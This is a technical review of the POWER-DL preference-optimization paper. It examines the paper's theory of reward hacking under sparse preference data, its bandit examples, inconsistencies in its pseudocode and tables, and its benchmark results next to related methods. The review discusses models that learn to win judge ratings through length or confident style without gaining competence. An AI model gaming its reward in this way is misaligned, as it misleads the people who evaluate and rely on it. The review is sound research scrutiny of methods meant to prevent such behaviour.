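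The theorem overstates the result for frequent pairs. Its bound on the squared difference between $\sigma(d)$ and $p$ shrinks to zero as training continues, but the rest-point equation leaves a permanent difference. With a 73% win rate and the largest $\gamma$ that the theorem allows, a model that starts at 50% settles at 59%. The proof extends an argument about reward models from *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024). That version requires training to last long enough for the model to learn the frequent pairs but stop before the labels have moved far, a condition the theorem omits.

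### The unlucky comparison again

In the Type II bandit, the good arm 3 starts with a parameter of 1 and loses its only comparison, against arm 1. With 1,000 comparisons in the dataset, a learning rate of 1 and $\gamma = 0.1$, the gap between the two arms' parameters moves from −1 to −0.993. The label falls from 1 to 0.27, which is the initial model's probability that arm 1 beats arm 3. The expected reward stays at 0.574, close to the initial 0.576, whereas DPO and POWER would lower it to 0.333. In a dataset of ten comparisons, the same comparison has a hundred times the weight, and the reward falls to 0.43.

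Dynamic labels preserve the initial model's mistakes in the same way. In the Type I bandit where the poor arm 3 starts at the cap, they would leave it there, and the expected reward would be 0.422, the same as with DPO. They help only where the initial model is better than the sparse data, and the update does not test whether it is.

### What the training code computes

The theory needs a win rate $p$ for each pair. In practice, Rashidinejad and Tian set the empirical preference equal to the observed label, so $p$ is always 1 for the recorded winner. The stationary label then reduces to the model's own sigmoid margin, and the update becomes

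$$l \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,l + \gamma\,\sigma(m), \qquad m = a^+-a^-+\frac1{n^+}-\frac1{n^-},$$

where $a^\pm$ are again the average log-probabilities per token and $n^\pm$ the lengths.

This substitution would be harmless if pairs appeared repeatedly in the data. Each record would have its own label, and the average of a pair's labels, all expressed as support for $y^1$, would start at $p$ and move toward $\sigma(d)$ at rate $\gamma$, just as $A$ does.

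However, preference datasets for language models seldom repeat a pair. If each of $N$ pairs appears once, they all have the same comparison frequency, $1/N$, so counts cannot distinguish sparse pairs from dense ones. Theorem 2 is also uninformative about a dense pair whose recorded winner never loses, because the theorem's convergence rate contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is then zero.

Any difference in treatment would have to come from generalization. If many similar pairs favor the same kind of response, their gradients add up and the margin grows before the label has moved much. A pair unlike any other has only its own gradient to increase its margin. This is an inference from the stated implementation, and Rashidinejad and Tian don't test it. A network can also memorize an isolated pair, in which case the pair's margin would grow quickly too and its label would stay high.

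Training also ends before the labels can move far. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\sigma(m)$ held at 0.6, five updates lower a label from 1 to $0.6 + 0.4\times0.9^5 \approx 0.84$, and the fifth has no effect on training because it comes after the last pass over the data. The table applies the same calculation to the four training setups, which combine the smaller HelpSteer2 dataset and the larger Zephyr dataset with base and instruct models, assuming one label update per pass.

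| Setup | γ | Passes | Label in last pass if σ(m) = 0.6 | Lowest possible label in last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 0.1 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 0.1 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Zephyr, base | 0.1 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Zephyr, instruct | 0.3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

No label can fall below one half before the last pass ends, so even a wrong label still favors the recorded winner. However, dynamic labels give the preference term a finite optimum. With a label of 0.86, the term stops raising the margin once $\beta m$ reaches about 1.8, whereas a label of 1 sets no limit. At these settings, dynamic labels work much like label smoothing that increases slowly during training.

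The printed pseudocode also starts every label at 0, while the update rule in the theory starts them at 1. Taken literally, the pseudocode would train the first pass on reversed preferences, so the 0 is presumably a misprint.

The second difference could matter more. The loss multiplies the margin by $\beta$, so a pair's gradient is zero at $l=\sigma(\beta m)$, but the printed update moves the label toward $\sigma(m)$. At $\beta = 10$ and a margin of 0.1 nats per token, these values are 0.73 and 0.52. Unless $\beta$ is 1, the label and the margin can both stop changing only when $m=0$, so long training would make the model indifferent instead of preserving its initial preference. Of the four selected values of $\beta$ (10, 20, 1 and 2), only the value of 1 for the Zephyr base setup avoids this. If the code follows the pseudocode, short training helps protect the model.

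### Fixed labels and labels that follow the model

Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO) uses the same soft label for every pair throughout training. It gives weight $1-c$ to the recorded preference and $c$ to its reverse, so the loss for a single comparison is lowest at a finite margin, $\log\frac{1-c}{c}$.

Fixed smoothing is not enough in the Type II bandit. Even at $c=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the largest values that Rashidinejad and Tian tried, reaching the optimum would require $\theta(3)$ to fall by 8.5. It can fall by only 1, so the good arm still ends at its lower limit. Fixed smoothing also affects well-covered pairs. At $c=0.1$, it lowers the target for a pair with a 73% win rate to 68%.

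*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labeled comparisons, and tested each on seven sets of prompts. cDPO lost to ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 tests, although these were single runs judged by a reward model.

Zhu and colleagues' iterative data smoothing is much closer to dynamic labels. It trains a reward model and, after each epoch, moves every label toward the probability that the reward model assigns to that preference. POWER-DL's implemented update has the same form, with the language model's margin in place of the reward gap. Zhu and colleagues had also already used the same motivating example, a three-armed bandit in which the expected number of comparisons involving the third arm is one.

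Rashidinejad and Tian argue that earlier label updates don't guarantee that the trained model stays close to an initial model that already has preferences. This is true of the equations Zhu and colleagues analyze, which have a single rest point at a gap of 0 and a label of 1/2. But those equations use one shared label for wins and losses, while the algorithm gives each comparison its own label. Averaging the separate labels over repeated comparisons gives the same line of rest points as Theorem 2.

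More importantly, a reward model with a new output layer hasn't yet learned which responses are better, so preserving its initial state only keeps it roughly neutral about rare pairs. POWER-DL instead applies the labels to a language model that can already prefer good responses, so it can preserve that preference.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their method on neural networks. They took dialogues that people had compared, relabeled them using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and trained smaller reward models on the new labels. Test loss began to rise after one or two epochs with ordinary labels but kept falling with smoothing. They used a label rate of 0.7, far above POWER-DL's 0.1 to 0.3, and restored the best checkpoint after each epoch because bad labels from one epoch can harm the next. The experiment shows that smoothed labels can limit overfitting in a network,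 but it didn't measure their effect on rare and common kinds of comparison separately.

### Can a model's margin reveal a bad label?

PLC-DPO offers more direct evidence on generalization. It compares each pair's DPO margin with a running average over recent batches and uses the result to treat the recorded label as correct, reversed or uninformative. With 20% of the labels corrupted, the resulting score ranked a corrupted pair above an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model's margin can therefore help identify wrong labels even without repeated counts.

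The test concerns labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. In Type II reward hacking, the data may contain few similar pairs that would expose a misleading label. A DPO margin also starts at zero for every pair, so it can reflect what the model learned during training, but not what it already did well.

Labels that follow the model can also reinforce its errors. Cho and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with ordinary DPO and making only confident corrections. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method won an average of 59% of comparisons with DPO across four test sets. Without the initial phase and the confidence rule, it won 49%, slightly worse than no correction. POWER-DL has no separate initial phase, but its first pass uses the recorded labels and its small $\gamma$ delays later changes.

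POWER-DL may give up some benefits of stronger correction. When Cho and colleagues removed the option to reverse a label, the average fell to 52%. They did not test POWER-DL.

### Labels and the SFT term together

No theorem covers POWER-DL as a whole. Theorem 1 covers POWER with fixed labels, and Theorem 2 covers changing labels in a bandit without the SFT term. Rashidinejad and Tian leave a joint analysis to future work, because the argument for dynamic labels would have to extend beyond bandits to general function classes.

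The Type II bandit shows why the gap matters. At the stationary label the preference term has no gradient, but the SFT term still changes $\theta(3)$ with slope

$$\eta\beta\left[\frac{1-l}{N}-\pi(3)\right].$$

Arm 3's probability is at least 1/3, so this slope is negative for any dataset of more than three comparisons. The SFT term keeps lowering the good arm's probability, and the label follows the model's new preference without restoring the old one. So for any positive $\eta$, the combined method reaches the same uniform policy as POWER alone when run to the end.

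The decline is slow. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$, a learning rate of 1 and 1,000 comparisons, arm 3 takes roughly 2,300 steps to reach the floor, while a frequently compared pair settles within tens of steps. Dynamic labels can protect the initial model between those two points if training stops in time.

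## Do the experiments show less reward hacking?

Rashidinejad and Tian tested POWER-DL in 2024 on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which were small even then. POWER-DL outscored 13 other methods on their main chat benchmark. It is less clear that reduced reward hacking explains this result, because the tests measure the finished models' performance and don't identify which errors came from sparse data.

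### Models, data and judges

The main experiments use Llama-3-8B, and a shorter series uses Mistral-7B. Rashidinejad and Tian trained each model in four settings, which combine two prompt sources with two starting points. In the base settings, they fine-tuned the raw model on ordinary conversations and then trained it on existing preference data. The HelpSteer2 dataset supplied about 7,000 pairs of responses, which human annotators scored for helpfulness. The Zephyr settings, which follow the Zephyr training recipe, use about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

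In the instruct settings, training starts from a released chat model. This model first generates ten answers to each prompt for HelpSteer2 and five for Zephyr. A reward model, ArmoRM, then scores the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the chosen and rejected responses.

The 13 baselines include DPO, DPO+SFT, cDPO, IPO, chi-PO and SimPO. The other seven are R-DPO, which penalizes length; SPPO, which pulls each response's log-ratio toward a fixed target; CPO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which leave out the initial model; and ROPO, a loss for noisy labels. Rashidinejad and Tian tuned each method on validation data, trying two learning rates and a grid of method-specific values. The grids have 16 combinations each for POWER-DL and SimPO, five for DPO, and 25 each for DPO+SFT and cDPO.

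GPT-4 judged the models' answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the judge picks a model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's, and Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on harder prompts.

### The chat scores

Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by the Arena-Hard win rate, in percent, for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | Zephyr, base | Zephyr, instruct |
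|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0 / 2.4 | 33.4 / 23.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 33.4 / 23.0 |
| DPO | 18.5 / 10.0 | 40.9 / 29.6 | 22.5 / 13.3 | 44.2 / 38.4 |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3 / 7.9 | 39.9 / 27.0 | 19.1 / 9.5 | 46.0 / 39.0 |
| Chi-PO | 11.1 / 5.1 | 42.1 / 35.8 | 13.2 / 8.9 | 44.3 / 34.7 |
| SPPO | 26.2 / 11.8 | 42.0 / 29.5 | 16.1 / 9.1 | 42.6 / 35.9 |
| SimPO | 25.4 / 13.7 | 43.2 / 32.6 | 24.4 / 16.4 | 43.2 / 26.8 |
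| POWER | 29.6 / 19.0 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 46.9 / 38.0 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 / 21.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 | 27.0 / 17.3 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

The paper's headline gains over DPO, 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, come from the HelpSteer2 base setting. In the other settings, the gains over DPO are 4.5 to 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 to 5.2 on Arena-Hard. POWER-DL leads the best baseline in each setting by 2.6 to 5.3 points in length-controlled win rate.

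POWER-DL doesn't lead on every measure. Chi-PO has the highest Arena-Hard score in the HelpSteer2 instruct setting. In the Zephyr instruct setting, five baselines have a higher AlpacaEval win rate than POWER-DL before the correction for length, and POWER-DL beats DPO by only 0.1 points.

The length correction has the opposite effect in the HelpSteer2 base setting. DPO's raw win rate there is 3.5 points below its length-controlled one, while POWER-DL's two rates are almost equal. This suggests that POWER-DL gave longer answers than DPO. The Arena-Hard scores have no length correction, so some of the 11.5-point gain may be due to judge bias toward longer answers.

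The tables give no error bars. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 45% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points from the choice of prompts alone. For Arena-Hard, with 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points. Chi-PO's one-point lead is therefore too small to interpret. Results also vary between training runs. Çağatan and Akgün had to drop a dialogue dataset from their study because DPO failed to improve on its starting model and its results on that dataset differed widely from run to run.

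The Mistral experiments make luck a less likely explanation for POWER-DL's lead. Compared with five baselines, it again has the highest length-controlled win rate in all four settings, by 3.4 to 6.0 points, and the highest Arena-Hard score in each. The methods score similarly on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions out of ten. Among the trained Llama models, POWER-DL ties for the best MT-Bench score in three settings and trails by 0.1 in the fourth. In the two instruct settings, no method improves on the initial model's 8.3, although AlpacaEval scores rise by up to 16 points.

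### Which part of the method helps?

In the HelpSteer2 base setting, POWER without dynamic labels achieves 11.05 points of POWER-DL's 13.0-point gain over DPO. SimPO, the baseline most similar to POWER, gains 6.8 points over DPO. That leaves about 4.2 points for the features that distinguish POWER from SimPO, mainly the SFT term and the near-zero margin. In the Zephyr base setting, SimPO scores slightly higher than POWER on both benchmarks, so those features add nothing there.

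In the bandit examples, the SFT term protects POWER against reward hacking, but the tables include no run of POWER without that term. Adding an SFT term to DPO lowers the AlpacaEval score in three of the four Llama settings. This is imperfect evidence about POWER, because DPO+SFT doesn't normalize for length as POWER does.

SimPO's result also depends on tuning. Rashidinejad and Tian tried margins $\gamma$ of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, but not zero, which would have made SimPO most similar to POWER. The omission hardly matters at $\beta=10$, where the smallest margin requires the chosen response to lead by only 0.03 nats per token, but at $\beta=1$, the value they selected for POWER-DL in the Zephyr base setting, the required lead is 0.3 nats. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO did worse with no margin, so trying zero might not have helped.

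Comparison with the SimPO paper gives no consistent sign that Rashidinejad and Tian undertuned SimPO. That paper reported a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% for SimPO on a lightly fine-tuned Mistral-7B, while Rashidinejad and Tian obtained 16.1% in the corresponding Zephyr base setting. POWER-DL's 20.3% is higher than their SimPO score but lower than the SimPO paper's. On Mistral's chat model, however, they obtained 36.2% for SimPO, compared with 32.1% in the SimPO paper. Differences in training data, code and sampling could explain gaps of this size.

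Dynamic labels add 2.0 to 3.6 points to POWER's length-controlled win rate on Llama and 0.1 to 4.4 on Mistral. Several of these differences are small enough to be noise in a single test, but all eight are positive. If the labels made no difference and the tests were independent, that would happen by chance once in 256 times.

The gains don't follow the theory closely. Rashidinejad and Tian argue that POWER-DL helps more in the base settings because the data are further from the initial model. On AlpacaEval this holds for HelpSteer2, where the Llama gain over DPO is 13.0 points in the base setting and 6.3 in the instruct setting. But the gain is larger in the instruct setting for Zephyr (4.8 points, compared with 4.5 in the base setting) and on Mistral (6.0, compared with 4.7).

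Rashidinejad and Tian also ran an experiment with repeated training, which allows a rough comparison of dataset sizes. They split the Zephyr prompts into three parts and collected new responses from the current model in each round. After the first round, which used a third of the prompts, POWER-DL led DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. When they trained on all the prompts at once, it led by 4.8 points. If the gain came mainly from protection against sparse data, one would expect a larger lead on the smaller dataset. However, a single run is weak evidence, and the best settings may differ for smaller datasets. After three rounds, POWER-DL reached 46.6%, ahead of DPO and its exploratory variant XPO (both 42.4%) and SimPO (42.0%), but below the 49.0% it reached in one round on the full set.

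A further experiment varied $\beta$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ in the HelpSteer2 base setting, and the length-controlled win rate changed little. This makes the method easier to tune. But $\eta$ and $\gamma$ control how cautiously the method treats sparse data, so if caution produced most of the gain, changing them should have affected the win rate more.

### Mathematics and other skills

To argue that POWER-DL reduces reward hacking, Rashidinejad and Tian show that the trained models both score well in chat and keep the skills they had before. A model that had learned to get high chat scores at the expense of competence should do worse on tests with fixed answers. The researchers used eight such tests, including GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

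The HelpSteer2 base setting has the widest differences:

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0 | 37.1 | 49.5 | 33.6 | 53.5 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 32.5 | 51.0 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3 | 42.1 | 52.9 | 42.5 | 56.2 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 43.8 | 52.5 | 42.3 | 56.5 |
| SPPO | 26.2 | 38.8 | 54.2 | 42.7 | 56.3 |
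| ORPO | 24.0 | 15.6 | 61.4 | 40.4 | 52.9 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 23.4 | 59.6 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 35.3 | 61.0 | 40.1 | 56.1 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 36.5 | 61.0 | 40.3 | 56.3 |

The comparison with SimPO is the strongest evidence for the method. SimPO loses 13.7 points on GSM8K, far more than chance would explain, while the closely related POWER-DL loses 0.6 and scores higher in chat. Some change between SimPO and POWER therefore prevents most of the drop. The SFT term is a plausible cause, because DPO+SFT also scores almost ten points higher than DPO on GSM8K.

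Dynamic labels contribute little here. They raise the GSM8K score by 1.2 points in this setting and change it by −0.3 and +0.5 points in the two instruct settings. These differences are within the sampling error of a 1,319-problem test. The labels affect chat scores more clearly than the skills they are meant to protect.

In the HelpSteer2 instruct setting, POWER-DL's average rises from 62.5 to 63.2, just behind cDPO's 63.3. In the Zephyr instruct setting it rises to 63.7, but DPO+SFT, cDPO and chi-PO all score higher, even though Rashidinejad and Tian write that POWER-DL ranks among the top two or three methods on average in every setting.

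In the ICLR proceedings version, the Zephyr base rows for POWER-DL and ROPO are identical in all eight tests and the average, which looks like a copying error. The largest reported gains for POWER-DL over an initial model, about 7 points on GSM8K, 13 on TruthfulQA and 12 on IFEval, come from these identical rows. POWER without dynamic labels has a separate row, in which TruthfulQA rises by 7.7 points and IFEval by 15.6, but GSM8K falls by about 1.

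The DPO and SimPO rows in the same setting are identical except for their GSM8K scores, 52.8 and 42.8, and the resulting averages. SPPO's scores in the HelpSteer2 instruct setting are also identical to DPO's in the Zephyr instruct setting. Separately trained models are very unlikely to agree to one decimal place on so many tests. The tables don't show which rows are correct, so the Zephyr base setting can't support a claim about POWER-DL's effect on mathematics. The HelpSteer2 base comparison has no such duplicates.

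### What can these tests detect?

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also treats small changes on GSM8K and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a sign that training against a reward model did not cause reward hacking. But stable scores don't rule out reward hacking, because a model can learn to get higher ratings from a judge by giving long or confident answers and still solve the same arithmetic problems. A large drop in these scores would show that training did harm, though the cause may be ordinary forgetting.

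The chat benchmarks have a related weakness, because GPT-4 both labeled UltraFeedback and judged the tests. A model trained on that dataset can therefore gain by learning GPT-4's preferences. This can't explain the largest gain, which came from human-scored data, but GPT-4 still judged that result. The paper includes one sample from this setting, a riddle that names two racehorses and asks how many horses are in the story. The initial model and GPT-4 answer two. POWER-DL's model answers that there could be "anywhere from two to many", since the horses may have raced others. Rashidinejad and Tian present this as deeper reasoning, but a reader could as easily call it a worse answer to a simple question.

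A direct test of reward hacking would compare the reward a model has learned to maximize with an independent measure of quality. Çağatan and Akgün did this in their summarization experiments, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the finished models. They used only one task and small models because over-optimization is hard to measure reliably in more complex setups. Even in this simple setup, what they treated as the true reward was only a proxy.

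Testing the theory of POWER-DL would also require varying how often the data cover a given kind of response, which none of the experiments does. Type II reward hacking should be worst when a strong initial model is trained on comparisons from another source, but no setting combines these conditions. The base settings use outside data, but their initial models win at most 8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while the instruct settings train strong models on their own responses.

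The labels in the instruct settings also differ from the random draws in the theory. ArmoRM always gives a response the same score, and any bias it has, such as scoring a certain style too high, can affect thousands of pairs in the same direction. Picking the best of ten answers by score also favors answers that the reward model overrates. More data would not average these errors out, and POWER-DL cannot detect them when they are common.

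Human labels can be systematically wrong too. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the sources of error in large preference datasets. The origin of the data may also matter a lot. Chi-PO falls well below DPO in both Llama base settings but matches or beats it on AlpacaEval in the instruct settings, where the data come from the initial model, as Chi-PO's guarantee assumes. A simpler explanation is that staying close to the initial model hurts performance more when that model is weak.

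Later experiments have controlled label errors directly. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) flips 20%, 30% or 40% of labels at random and trains a small network to weight each pair. At 20% and 30%, the weights for flipped pairs differ clearly from those for clean ones. Random flips let researchers check whether a method gives wrong labels less weight, but they don't reproduce sparse coverage.

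### Replication and later work

A limited search in December 2026 did not find the paper's ICLR reviews, released code for POWER-DL, an independent replication or a later paper that uses the method as a baseline. Rashidinejad and Tian built their experiments on OpenRLHF, an open training library, and list the values they selected, so another group could attempt a replication. The other group would first have to resolve the discrepancies between the printed pseudocode and the theory.

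Later work on unreliable preferences has often used older methods for comparison. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), for example, lists as baselines DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO, a DPO variant that corrects the loss for a known rate of label errors.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) address almost the same problem as POWER. They note that developers often train small models on responses from proprietary systems whose output probabilities they can't obtain. Their method, PEPO, splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a DPO-style model on each. When generating a response, it favors answers that all the models consider reasonably probable. They report improvements over DPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion.

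PEPO trains each model on a different part of the data and uses the lowest probability any model gives a response. A lucky comparison can mislead only one model, so the others keep the poor response's probability low. An unlucky comparison also misleads only one model, but because PEPO uses the lowest probability, it could still give a good response too low a probability. The method therefore targets Type I reward hacking and leaves Type II unsolved.
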